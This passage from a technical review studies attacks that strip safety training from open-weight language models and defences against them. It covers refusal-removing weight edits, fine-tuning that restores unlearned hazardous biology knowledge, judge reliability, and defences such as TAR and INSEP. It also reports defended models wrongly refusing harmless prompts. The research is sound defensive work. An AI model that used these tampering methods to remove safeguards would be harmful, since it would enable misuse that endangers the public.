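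The amount of text the keyword program reads affects how many refusals it counts. When it read whole answers, its refusal rate was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's. Most of the excess came from long answers that WildGuard counted as compliance but that used words such as "illegal" or "harmful" late in the text.

Keywords and WildGuard also agreed less after a model was edited. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.73 for the original models and 0.39 for the edited ones. WildGuard and a second judge model still had a kappa of 0.82 after editing. That is reassuring, but two models can make the same mistakes, and Young had no human labels to show which method was right.

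Other researchers have compared judges with people. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight scoring methods to the same 1,040 answers to jailbreak prompts, and the resulting success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. Human labellers counted 48 successes. OpenAI's moderation tool counted 58, so its overall rate looked plausible, but 45 of those were wrong and it missed 35 of the 48 that people had found. The rate also depended on the threshold. On one judge's scale from 1 to 5, it was 4.6 per cent if a rating of 3 or higher counted as a success and 1.3 per cent if only a 5 did.

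A tester can correct for a judge's errors by measuring them on a sample that people have labelled. Precision is the share of answers marked harmful by the judge that really are harmful. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches. Together they give:

true rate = reported rate × precision / recall

If a judge reports that 40 per cent of attacks succeeded, and it has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6, the true rate is 60 per cent. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured precision and recall on 596 labelled answers. Three general-purpose models used as judges had a precision between 0.81 and 0.94, but their recall ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. Some researchers correct only for precision, which would leave most of these judges' error uncorrected.

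The correction works only if the labelled sample resembles the answers in the test. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) gives strong reason to doubt that an old sample will do. It found that judges that had agreed well with people in earlier validation performed close to chance when the attacks and the attacked models changed. Of 6,642 answers that the small StrongREJECT judge had marked as harmful, people judged only 1,437 to be harmful. That error rate isn't typical, because one of the attacks made up to 10,000 attempts at each request, which gave the judge many chances to make a mistake. An attack search creates a similar risk because it makes many attempts and keeps the one the judge scores highest.

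The score is harder to trust when the same judge guides the attack and scores the result. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tested one jailbreak method with three judge models in this double role. The method's reported success rate was 6 per cent with one judge and 88 per cent with another. For the final score, a tester should use a judge that had no part in the search, as Young did.

Errors damage a ranking most when they vary from model to model. When Hossain and colleagues used the small StrongREJECT judge, the TAR model averaged 0.41 across malicious attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76. With a larger judge, TAR's worst-case score was only 0.12 lower than the undefended model's. These gaps aren't directly comparable, because the first is between averages and the second is between maximums. But a reader who saw only the small judge's scores would probably think much better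 of the defence.

Models also sometimes fail to help even when they don't refuse. In the four larger pairs, the HarmBench classifier, another automatic judge, marked 75.1 per cent of the edited models' non-refusals as harmful, while WildGuard marked 55.8 per cent. The newer Qwen model looked more resistant after three of the four edits when Young counted refusals, and after all four when Young used the HarmBench classifier to count harmful answers instead.

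### What the KL cap misses

Young's cap limited first-token KL divergence, which was a poor guide to lost ability. Across 56 modified models, the rank correlation between this divergence and the change in average score on five benchmarks was −0.03. The main edits did little damage, with average changes between −4.2 and +0.9 points. But a variant of one low-rank edit lowered Gemma-4-31B's scores by 21.4 points on average, and by 53 points on one coding test, with a divergence of only 0.061.

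All 56 models had been chosen for a divergence of at most 0.1, and a correlation is harder to detect in such a narrow range, so the link could be stronger at larger divergences. Still, the result shows that a model can stay within this limit and be badly damaged.

A measure based on whole answers did better. Young took the original model's answers to 350 harmless prompts and calculated how much less likely the edited model was to write them:

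divergence = (1/T) Σ [ ln p(yₜ) − ln q(yₜ) ]

Here yₜ is the token at position t of the original model's answer, p and q are the probabilities that the original and edited models give it after the same preceding text, and T is the number of tokens. The measure's rank correlation with the change in benchmark scores was −0.48. The measure was 0.128 for the damaged Gemma model, compared with 0.007 for the ordinary version of the same edit. The measure can flag a suspicious model, but the correlation is too weak for it to replace the benchmarks.

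The same cap was also stricter for some attacks than for others. In the four larger pairs, it excluded a more effective trial in all 8 higher-rank searches but in only 15 of the 24 low-rank ones. Small changes in the cap could also matter a lot. For the newer Qwen model, the best higher-rank trial left 98 refusals out of 100 with a cap of 0.05, 63 with 0.1, and 21 with 0.2. These counts come from keyword matching on the search prompts, because Young ran the final test only on models selected with the 0.1 cap.

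### Prompts from different sources

Of the 972 final prompts, 772 came from four public collections. The other 200 were requests for malicious code, from a set that Young had helped to compile. In the Gemma pair the two sources gave opposite answers. After low-rank edits, the newer model refused 6.8 points less than the older one on the public prompts and 49.3 points more on the code prompts. The overall figure is their weighted average:

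(772 × −6.8 + 200 × 49.3) / 972 ≈ +4.7

So the small overall increase combines a modest fall with a very large rise, and a different mix of prompts would have turned it into a decrease. The OLMo increase was more robust because it appeared on both sets of prompts, at 45.2 points on the public prompts and 4.8 points on the code prompts.

Neither source of prompts is clearly better. All four public collections appeared before the oldest model in the audit, so developers could have trained their models to refuse those prompts. Such a model would score well without being more resistant in general. The code prompts are newer, but they cover only one kind of harm, and 15 of the 32 edited models in the larger pairs refused none of them. If both models in a pair refuse none of the prompts, the test can't distinguish between them.

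Overlap between the final prompts and the collection used for the search was a smaller problem. Forty-four of the final prompts matched or nearly matched a prompt in that collection. Leaving them out changed the differences between models by at most 1.9 points, although two differences were no longer statistically significant.

### A failed edit and better attacks elsewhere

Testing only one edit can make a vulnerable model look almost perfectly resistant. One low-rank edit left Gemma-4-31B's refusal rate almost unchanged, at 90.1 per cent of the prompts compared with 89.3 per cent for the original model. Another low-rank edit reduced the rate to 40.4 per cent, and the higher-rank edit reduced it to 0.6 per cent.

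Refusals normally fall gradually as an edit moves the model further from the original. In these search records, every trial with a divergence below 3 (30 times the cap) left at least 98 refusals out of 100, and refusals fell only in models so far from the original that they were unlikely to be useful. This was a warning sign, but Young could not establish why the edit failed. Excluding the failed edit changes the Gemma pair's average low-rank result from an increase of 4.7 points to a decrease of 1.1.

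As a further check, Young tested eight edited models that other people had already published, based on five of the models in the audit. Four refused less than the best version of the same model from Young's own searches. For the newer Qwen model, the refusal rate was 1.4 per cent for the published version and 14.0 per cent for Young's. For the newer OLMo model, the rates were 0.7 and 10.8 per cent. These four published models had moved further from their originals, but their average benchmark scores had changed by less than one point.

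The audit's strongest finding, that the newer OLMo model seemed to withstand the low-rank edits better than its predecessor, applies only to one kind of attack within one search budget. The higher-rank edit removed most of the newer model's refusals, and someone else had removed nearly all of them.

### Which way the errors point

Some errors make a model look safer than it is, and others make it look worse:

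| Source of error | Effect on apparent resistance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A failed edit, or only one kind of edit | Overstates | The test lacks an attack that works |
| A search that stops too early | Overstates | Better settings remain untried |
| One fixed answer per prompt | Overstates | An attacker can ask again and get a different answer |
| A KL cap that rejects useful models | Overstates | Successful attacks don't count |
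| A judge that treats disclaimers as refusals | Overstates | Some harmful answers look like refusals |
| A winning trial that nobody re-scores | Understates | Its score is partly luck |
| A KL cap that admits damaged models | Understates | Attacks count although the model has lost ability |
| Harmful trials that pass a benchmark cap by luck | Understates | The search reports the most harmful trial that passes |
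| A judge that treats useless answers as harmful | Understates | Failed attacks count as successes |
| The seed or the source of the prompts | Either | The direction varies from model to model |

Young's audit had several of the errors that overstate resistance. In 8 of its 42 main searches, better trials still turned up after the 75th, with up to 14 fewer refusals out of 100. Each model answered each prompt only once, always generating the most probable next token, and Young switched off step-by-step reasoning. The remaining refusal rates are therefore best read as upper limits on how much refusal would survive a more determined attacker.

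Errors that affect two models equally matter less when comparing them, because they cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Seed noise doesn't cancel, and neither do errors that affect the models differently, such as a judge's error that is larger for one model's writing style or an edit that works on one model but fails on the other.

### A minimum audit

From these results Young derives a minimum standard for auditing how well refusals survive weight edits:

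- at least one low-rank and one higher-rank edit
- two or more seeds for each model and edit
- test prompts from more than one source, none of them used in the search
- at least two automatic judges, with people checking some of their labels
- results at more than one KL cap
- a whole-answer measure of divergence and separate capability tests.

For the human check, Young recommends a random sample of answers on which the judges disagree and a smaller sample on which they agree, because judges that agree can both be wrong. With 100 disagreements from each pair of models, the tester could estimate an error rate near 10 per cent to within about 6 points, since 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100) is 0.059. The tester would also check 50 answers on which the judges agree.

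Most organisations that release models of this size can afford the extra computing. The 31 searches that Young timed on the larger models took 18.1 hours in total on a single graphics processor, so a second seed would add roughly another 18 hours, plus the time to test the additional models. Young's own audit fell short of the standard because it used a second seed only for the small pair and nobody checked the judges' labels.

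The standard also doesn't cover fine-tuning, randomly sampled answers, or models that reason before answering. A developer making a claim about any of these has to add it to the audit.

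## What searched attacks show about refusal hardening

Young's audit tested models with ordinary safety training. Other researchers have trained models specifically to keep refusing after someone tampers with them. In tests so far, most of these defences have failed against strong fine-tuning with well-chosen settings, and those that keep harm lower tend to make the model much less capable. Progress against weight edits is clearer, mainly because of INSEP, a defence from November 2026.

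### How the defences are meant to work

Ordinary safety training adjusts a model's weights so that the model refuses harmful requests now. TAR, the method introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, adjusts them so that the model would still refuse after a fine-tuning attack. It does this by running small attacks during training. Each round has four steps:

1. The program fine-tunes a copy of the current model on harmful data for 64 steps.
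2. It measures how much of the safeguard the copy has lost.
3. It changes the original weights in the direction that would have made the copy safer.
4. In the same update, it corrects any drift in how the model handles harmless text.

The objective has two levels, because the simulated attack is itself an optimisation that runs inside the developer's optimisation. If θ stands for the model's weights, TAR looks for the θ that minimises:

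a × E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + b × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is an average over the attacks used in training. L_TR measures how badly the safeguard has failed after the attack, L_retain measures damage to ordinary behaviour, and the numbers a and b set the balance between them. The simulated attacker reduces the model's error on harmful examples at the inner level. The developer works at the outer level, looking for starting weights from which that attack achieves as little as possible.

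L_retain has two parts, the model's error in predicting harmless text and a penalty for changing its internal representations of that text:

L_retain(θ) = E[ error(θ, x) + ‖h(θ, x) − h(θ₀, x)‖² ]

In this formula, x is a harmless text, h is the model's internal representation of it, and θ₀ stands for the weights before this training began.

When TAR calculates its update, it treats the attack as a fixed shift, attack(θ) = θ + δ. A real attacker who started from different weights would end up with a different δ, so this shortcut may matter. An exact calculation would have to account for how each change to the starting weights alters the whole attack, which may not be feasible for a large model.

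The choice of L_TR also matters. When TAR's developers tried to maximize the simulated attacker's error, it rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again. For unlearning, they switched to a measure that kept working throughout the simulated attack. The finished unlearning models were still unstable in the first steps of an attack, a similar weakness that Qi and colleagues exploited.

When TAR is used to harden refusal, L_TR rewards the attacked copy for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer. The developers' own results were modest. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded an average of 63.9 per cent of the time against the TAR version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 72.5 per cent against the ordinary version. Before any attack, the TAR version scored 6.3 out of 10 in a conversation test, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary one.

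Booster, a defence from 2024, looks at a single harmful training step and limits what that step can gain. If h(θ) is the model's error on harmful examples and θ′ stands for the weights after one simulated harmful step, the gain is:

gain = h(θ) − h(θ′)

Booster adds this gain, multiplied by a constant, to the usual training loss. If one step reduces the error from 3.0 to 2.4, training with Booster moves the model towards weights from which the same step would reduce it only to, say, 2.9. An attacker should then need more steps to get the same result.

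Circuit breakers, also called representation rerouting, change how the model represents harmful requests internally. Training pushes each of these representations to be at right angles to the original one, so the later layers no longer get the signal they need to write a harmful answer. Contrastive representation learning (CRL) instead moves the representations of harmful requests away from those of harmless ones.

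Neither method simulates fine-tuning, so there is less reason to expect either to survive it. In tests by TAR's developers, the circuit-breaker version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct was easier to jailbreak after fine-tuning than the ordinary version, with attacks succeeding 84.8 per cent of the time.

### Results for 21 models

In TAMPERBENCH, Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters and found an effective attack on every model. For each model, the most harmful attack within their 10 per cent capability cap had a harm score above 0.74.

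TAR lowered worst-case harm by 0.12 compared with the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was only about 0.18, against 0.45.

The low starting score also makes the TAR result less certain. The cap allows this model to lose only 1.8 percentage points of accuracy, which is less than the standard error of the measured loss (about 2.3 points if the two scores' errors are independent). An attack that did no damage would therefore appear to exceed the cap about one time in five.

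Ordinary post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect on tamper resistance. In the first public version of TAMPERBENCH, from February 2026, Qwen3-8B had an average harm score of 0.74 after malicious attacks, lower than its base model's 0.83. The Llama-3-8B assistant scored 0.77, higher than its base model's 0.70.

The parts of the harm score help explain the reversal. After the attacks, Qwen3-8B refused more often than its base model (19 per cent against 12) and gave slightly less specific and convincing answers when it complied. The two Llama models refused at similar rates, 15 per cent for the assistant and 19 for the base model, but the assistant's answers were better. In a small sample of answers the researchers read, the Llama base models often continued the text of a request instead of replying to it. Some of their apparent resistance was therefore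 a weakness at following instructions.

These differences had largely disappeared in the later version for the data-mining conference KDD. In that version, the averages of all the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were within 0.03 of each other.

### Rebuilding and tuning the defences

A test of one published model can't show whether the same defence would do better on another model or with other settings. So for the KDD version, Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences on three models and tuned the settings of some of the defences.

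A badly rebuilt defence would fail for the wrong reason, so they checked several against earlier results:

- T-Vaccine disturbs the model's internal representations in selected layers during safety training. In one of its developers' own tests, the rebuilt version gave harmful answers 7 per cent of the time, compared with the 15 per cent that the developers had reported.
- SDD trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests, so that harmful fine-tuning also damages its general ability. The rebuilt version withstood fine-tuning on 10 examples, and with 50 or 100 examples the model lost general ability, as intended.
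- TAR was the least convincing. Over five attacks from the original TAR paper, the rebuilt version averaged 0.717 for harm, against 0.760 without the defence.

The T-Vaccine and SDD checks make it less likely that poor results under stronger attacks come from mistakes in the code. The TAR check is harder to interpret, because a reduction of 0.043 could mean either a weak copy or a weak defence. A weak defence is plausible, since the original developers also found only a modest improvement in refusal.

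Tuning a defence reverses the usual attack search. The optimiser proposes settings for the defence, a program trains the defended model and attacks it, and the optimiser minimises the harm score after the attack. Since the harm score is the only objective, the tester has to check separately that the chosen defence hasn't ruined the model.

Under a deliberately weakened attack on Qwen3-8B, tuning Booster cut harm from 0.56 to 0.07, so testing a defence at its default settings can badly underrate it. But under the strong attack, harm stayed at 0.82 or more.

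The attacker has an advantage because the developer must settle on a defence before release, while the attacker can study the finished model and tune the attack to it. A fair test should therefore tune the defence as well as possible, then run a new attack search against it. A defence that has beaten only the attack used to tune it may not work against others.

Readers also need to check which version of a method a study used. The tuned defences included TAR-V, a variant of TAR from the T-Vaccine code. TAR-V simulates an attacker that takes one step instead of 64. A result for TAR-V is weak evidence about full TAR, because the length of the simulated attack is central to the method.

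### Why Triplet lost its lead

In the February version, Triplet was the leading defence. It combines circuit breaking with contrastive representation learning, the idea behind CRL. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered average harm after malicious attacks by 0.25 and left the MMLU-Pro score almost unchanged. In the KDD version, CRL performs about the same as no defence under malicious attacks.

It would be easy to conclude that the method had failed a second test, as TAR and RepNoise did. But several other results changed between the versions:

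| | February 2026 | KDD version |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in the capability test | 140 | 560 |
| Worst-case harm, all 21 models | Above 0.68 | Above 0.74 |
| Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average after malicious attacks | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average after benign fine-tuning | At least 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Reduction in worst-case harm from TAR | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The undefended model's scores changed too, so at least part of the difference comes from the test rather than the defences. The pattern fits stronger malicious attacks, though the change in the capability test may also have affected which trials counted. A more lenient judge can't be the whole explanation, because it would have raised the scores for both malicious and benign fine-tuning, but one rose and the other fell. The number of trials can't explain the difference either, since both versions used 40 per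 search.

With 140 questions and an accuracy of 44 per cent, the standard error of a difference between two scores is about 6 percentage points, again assuming independent errors. The cap allowed a loss of only 4.4 points, so many trials in the February version must have passed or failed by luck. Triplet was unusually exposed to this because harmful attacks on it evidently existed just beyond the cap. Its harm score rose by at least 0.10 when Hossain and colleagues relaxed the cap from 10 to 20 per cent.

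Even in February, Triplet's worst-case score was only 0.01 below that of the undefended model. Its lead was only in the average over attacks.

The difference may also come from the defended models. The February tests used weights published by the defences' own developers, while the KDD version added rebuilt defences, and a rebuilt model can be weaker than the original. Running the same Triplet weights through both sets of attacks would separate the effect of the attacks from that of the models. Until someone does that, it is safest to assume that Triplet's lead depended on the details of the February test.

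### Why hardening wears off

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) offers a more general explanation of these failures. It reviews 15 defences and finds that each prepares the model for a limited kind of attacker. Some guard against small disturbances of the model. Others change the representations the model has at the time of training, or simulate a short attack. The rest link harmful and ordinary behaviour, so that learning to be harmful damages ordinary behaviour too. These defences protect the model only close to its released weights or along a short path from them, and nothing maintains the protection after release. An attacker who keeps training will eventually move the model beyond the region the defence covers.

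To test this, the researchers applied six defences to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on harmful data at three step sizes, which made 72 runs, and did the same to the undefended models. Each run passed through the data three times, and they measured harm and capability at 21 points in each run.

In all 72 defended runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release, and the harm score rose by 0.372 on average. The defences made almost no difference on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the largest step size. The six defended models finished with scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one finished at 0.528.

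The result of 72 out of 72 counts any increase, and the smallest was only 0.022, so it is less decisive than it sounds. A defence called VAA kept harm on the Zephyr model below 0.07 at every step size, but it also made the model much less capable. The defended model started at 0.425 on a set of general benchmarks, compared with 0.664 for the undefended one.

Some of the other runs would look different under a capability cap:

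| Defence and model | Harm, start to end | Capability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2-7B | 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3-8B | Peak of 0.363, then 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |

All three rows use the largest step size. The attack on Vaccine, an older relative of T-Vaccine, made the model both more harmful and more capable, so the defence clearly failed. The CTRAP model lost about 13 per cent of its capability, so its final copy would fail a 10 per cent cap on capability loss, although an earlier copy might pass. The VAA version of Qwen3-8B ended close to chance on four-option questions. An attacker would have stopped sooner, so a fair score should use the most harmful usable copy from the whole run rather than the last one.

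If, as Zloczower and colleagues propose, a defence protects a region around the released weights, harm should stay low at first and climb once training has moved the model out of that region. The rise was delayed in some runs, but in most, harm rose during the first pass through the data, over the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

That leaves two possibilities. The protected regions may be very small, in which case simulating longer attacks during training should help. Or these defences may never have offered much protection against this attack, in which case longer simulations would not help. A developer could test this by training the same defence against simulated attacks of several lengths and checking whether longer simulations make the protection last correspondingly longer. The runs in *A Few Steps Further* can't show which is true, partly because the attacks started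 with very gentle steps, so the early measurements don't show how little training a faster attack would need.

Nothing maintains the protection after release, but that is true of everything a model has learned, including its ability to write French. Enough training can change any of it. Safety depends on how much training that takes, and the amount can't be derived from a general argument about limited attackers.

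The experiments also tested only some of the methods in question, including Booster but not TAR, circuit breakers or CRL. None of the six defences tested belonged to the group that works by changing representations. Each run used a single seed. The study provides strong evidence that a result at one training budget doesn't carry over to a larger one, but weaker evidence about why it doesn't.

### INSEP and weight edits

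The best recent case for progress is *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence developed at JPMorgan Chase against a different kind of attack, edits to the model's weights. These edits exploit a difference between the model's internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier defences mostly leave that difference in place and train the model to refuse even after an edit. INSEP tries to remove the difference, so that an attacker has little to exploit.

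It measures the difference with a ratio. Every prompt has a position along the direction that the edit targets. If m is the average position of a group of prompts and v is the variance of their positions, then:

separability = (m_harmful − m_harmless)² / (v_harmful + v_harmless)

Suppose the harmful prompts have an average position of 4, the harmless ones have an average of 0, and both variances are 1. The separability is then 16/2, or 8. If training moves the harmful average to 1 without changing the variances, the separability falls to 0.5. Halving all the positions would leave it at 8, because the averages would be 2 and 0 and both variances would be 0.25.

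In each round of training, the program draws a batch of prompts, picks out the ones still easiest to separate, and adjusts the model to make them overlap. A model could satisfy this goal by no longer recognising harmful requests. To prevent that, INSEP also trains the model to reproduce its original refusals and its original answers to harmless prompts. It further trains the model to refuse even when the user has written a compliant opening for its answer.

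Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six other defences on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The attacks were prefilling and four kinds of weight edit, one of which was an automated search. They trained every defence with three different seeds and repeated most of the attacks with three seeds, which gave 33 harm measurements for each defence on each model. This makes the results much less likely to reflect a lucky run than those of most tests in this field.

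Their main score multiplies three quantities:

composite = (1 − harm) × lowest quality score × share of exam accuracy kept

The three quality scores are the share of answers that are coherent, the share that address the question, and the share of harmless prompts that the model doesn't wrongly refuse. The composite uses the lowest of the three, so a defence that produces incoherent answers can't make up for them with high scores on the other two. On Qwen2.5-7B, INSEP's harm averaged 0.075 over the five attacks, its lowest quality score was 0.936, and it lost no exam accuracy, so its composite was (1 − 0.075) × 0.936, or about 0.87.

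| Defence | Average composite, eight models | Harm after the automated search, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.171 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.563 | 0.909 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.598 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.517 | 0.862 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.770 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.847 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.847 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.048 |

ART, like ReFAT, trains a model to refuse even after an edit. AMRA, which disguises the representations linked to refusal, had the lowest harm after the automated search, but only 54 per cent of the model's answers were coherent. Brugere and colleagues also found that, on six of the eight models, some other defence had lower harm than INSEP but damaged the model each time. Latent adversarial training, for example, reduced harm on Llama-3.2-1B to 0.003, but the model refused 86 per cent of harmless prompts.

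INSEP had small side effects on Qwen2.5-7B. The model wrongly refused 6.4 per cent of harmless prompts, compared with 5.1 per cent without a defence, and its exam accuracy hardly changed. INSEP worked less well on some other models, and on Mistral-7B its composite score of 0.629 was barely higher than ART's 0.614.

The table exaggerates INSEP's lead because every defence ran at its default settings. INSEP's developers had chosen some of its defaults, such as its training prompts, after running experiments, while the rival defences kept their published settings. Brugere and colleagues also searched for better settings for five of the seven defences, training 100 versions of each. They left out Booster and latent adversarial training because of training problems. The search raised composite scores by up to 0.32. On Qwen2.5-7B, circuit breakers rose from 0.459, slightly worse than no defence,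 to 0.763, the best result for any rival.

INSEP was still ahead. Even when the formula uses only the most successful of the five attacks, its composite on that model is (1 − 0.171) × 0.936 = 0.776. INSEP was the only defence trained against prefilling, but that doesn't explain its lead. Over the four weight edits alone, harm on Qwen2.5-7B averaged 0.09 with INSEP, 0.36 with ART and 0.61 with no defence.

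The most important gap in Brugere and colleagues' tests is harmful fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat. An attacker who can't remove an INSEP model's refusals by editing the model can try fine-tuning it instead. Kuo and colleagues exposed the opposite weakness when they broke defences against fine-tuning with simpler attacks. Developers of open-weight models need protection against both kinds of attack.

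The weight edits were also a limited test. The prompts that guided them largely overlapped with INSEP's training prompts, though the defence also held when the attacker's prompts came from a separate source. None of the attacks searched for a new direction by optimising against the defended model. Qi and colleagues broke TAR by studying its weaknesses, and nobody should rely on INSEP until independent testers have attacked it in the same way.

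### What the failures do and don't rule out

In the fine-tuning experiments, strong, well-tuned attacks defeated TAR, Booster, CRL and several similar methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters. A developer who uses one of these methods should assume that a determined attacker can still produce a harmful and fairly capable model.

Searched attacks don't show that hardening refusals is impossible. Most of the methods are only a few years old, and some had little training. TAR's developers ran 100 rounds to harden refusals, compared with 750 for unlearning. INSEP's results against weight edits would also have been hard to predict from earlier defences, several of which did worse than no defence on some models.

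Making attacks harder can still be useful despite these failures. TAR's developers exclude attackers who could use a large fraction of the model's pretraining compute, because such attackers could train their own model without safeguards. A defence that forced attackers to use nearly that much compute would be about as useful as a defence can be, even though it could still be broken. Smaller increases may help against careless customers and unskilled attackers, and the tuned Booster model did very well against the weakened attack.

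How much a defence helps therefore depends on how much more computing an attack needs to succeed. The tester can measure this by attacking the undefended model in the same way and comparing the computing needed to reach the same harm score. If an attack costs tens of dollars, almost anyone could still afford it at ten times the price, but most individuals could not at ten thousand times. In most of the runs by Zloczower and colleagues, the defended models took about as much training to become harmful as the undefended ones, so the increase was probably small.

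## What they show about unlearning and data filtering

After unlearning or data filtering, a model may be willing to answer a dangerous question but get it wrong, so the attacker has to give it knowledge, which isn't the case for a model with hardened refusals. Testers therefore measure harm by the share of dangerous-knowledge questions the model gets right, as Dahlgren and Muhamed did. Several of the studies below use the biology part of the WMDP benchmark, where guessing scores about 25 per cent.

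In tests so far, short fine-tuning has brought back most of the knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. The effects of data filtering lasted far longer in a test on models with 6.9 billion parameters, though reversing them would probably cost less than $100 in computing.

### Recovery or new learning

Fine-tuning a model on biology papers can raise its score either by bringing back knowledge that unlearning had only hidden or by teaching it the subject from the papers. Enough training would teach almost any model the subject, so a higher score doesn't prove that the unlearning failed.

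To tell the two apart, the tester needs a control, which is a model built in the same way that never saw the dangerous material. The tester runs the same attack on both models and compares the gains:

excess recovery = (U₁ − U₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

Here U₀ and U₁ are the unlearned model's accuracy before and after the attack, and C₀ and C₁ are the control's. Suppose both models start at 26 per cent, and a short attack raises the unlearned model to 60 per cent and the control to 32. The control's gain suggests that 6 points of the unlearned model's 34-point rise are new learning, and the other 28 are evidence of hidden knowledge. After a much longer attack, both models might score 60 per cent. The excess would be zero even if the unlearning had removed nothing, so the tester has to measure accuracy early in the attack as well as at the end.

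*UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with a control retrained without the images to be forgotten. After the attack, every unlearned model produced fewer of the forgotten images than the control did for handwritten digits, but more for celebrity faces. A result for one kind of material may therefore be weak evidence about another.

A control is expensive because it must be trained from scratch. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided needing one in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They gave the attacker some of the facts that unlearning should have removed, then tested the models on other removed facts that couldn't be guessed from the first set. For example, learning the dates of some battles doesn't reveal the dates of others. Fine-tuning on the first set restored 88 per cent of the models' original accuracy on the second. The models couldn't have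 learned those answers from the attack data, so the information must still have been in the weights.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports a similar sign of hidden knowledge. When the researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on a small amount of biology text, the models also regained knowledge of cybersecurity, and fine-tuning on cybersecurity text also restored knowledge of biology. Unrelated encyclopedia text did not bring the knowledge back.

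A damaged model can also look as if it resists relearning. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), researchers attacked 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. Two versions in which unlearning had mostly affected the target subjects regained 27 and 30 percentage points of accuracy. Versions whose general behaviour had collapsed regained little, because they had lost most of their abilities.

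The starting score also matters, since a model that starts lower has further to rise. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) controls for this by comparing model copies with nearly the same accuracy before the attack. The copies treated with its new method still had less of the target knowledge after the attack, so the advantage didn't come from a different starting point.

### Unlearning undone within 16 steps

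*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* has one of the broadest comparisons of unlearning methods. The researchers used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints per method. A published TAR model brought the total to 65 models. They ran 11 attacks, five using prompts and six changing the weights or internal representations.

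To pick the best copy for each method, they calculated an unlearning score:

unlearning score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 0.25)

General ability is an average of two exams and a conversation test, with the conversation test counting for half. A model scores 1 if it can only guess on the hazardous questions and has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting lowered WMDP accuracy by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or 0.96. TAR lowered them by 0.42 and 0.38, so its score is only 0.09.

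The table gives WMDP accuracy in per cent for the best copy from each method:

| Method | Unlearning score | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.00 | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 0.96 | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 0.95 | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| PullBack & proJect | 0.85 | 31 | 32 | 64 |
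| RMU | 0.84 | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| Gradient Difference | 0.17 | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28 | 29 | 36 |

RMU, a common baseline, pushes the model's representations of dangerous text towards a random direction. The best prompt attack on representation rerouting raised accuracy by 2 points, while the best tampering attack raised it by 40. A tester who used only prompts would therefore have thought representation rerouting almost unbreakable.

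None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 steps or 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. So little training could hardly teach a model a subject, so most of the knowledge was probably already in the models, though the study had no control model that had never been trained on the material.

TAR was the exception, as only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its accuracy by more than 10 points. But the model had lost much of its usefulness, as in other tests of TAR. It scored 0.12 in the conversation test, compared with 0.78 for the original model.

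The researchers also tested whether tampering results could predict how well other attacks would work. On 64 of the 65 models, the stronger of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of five prompt attacks. On 60, it did at least as well as secret attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Fine-tuning results therefore usually match or overestimate what prompts can achieve, which makes them a useful caution even for closed models.

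It was less good at predicting which models would be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. Milder tampering, such as deleting some weights or fine-tuning on harmless text, predicted this better. With four attacks as predictors, including tampering results modestly raised the correlation with worst-case prompt attacks, from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models came from the same original model, so the relationship may differ for other models.

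Three underlying patterns explained 89 per cent of the variation in how well the 11 attacks worked. Many attacks seem to exploit related weaknesses, so a tester with a small budget should gain more from a different kind of attack than from another version of the same one. Malicious fine-tuning differed from the rest, so the other attacks can't substitute for it in a test.

### Keeping the knowledge out

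Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, which is the main argument for filtering at that stage. The best-known test of the idea is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. Their full filter works in three stages:

1. A language model reads 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology and lists their key terms.
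2. A program looks for these terms in every training document and keeps any document with fewer than two. About 92 per cent of the pretraining documents passed.
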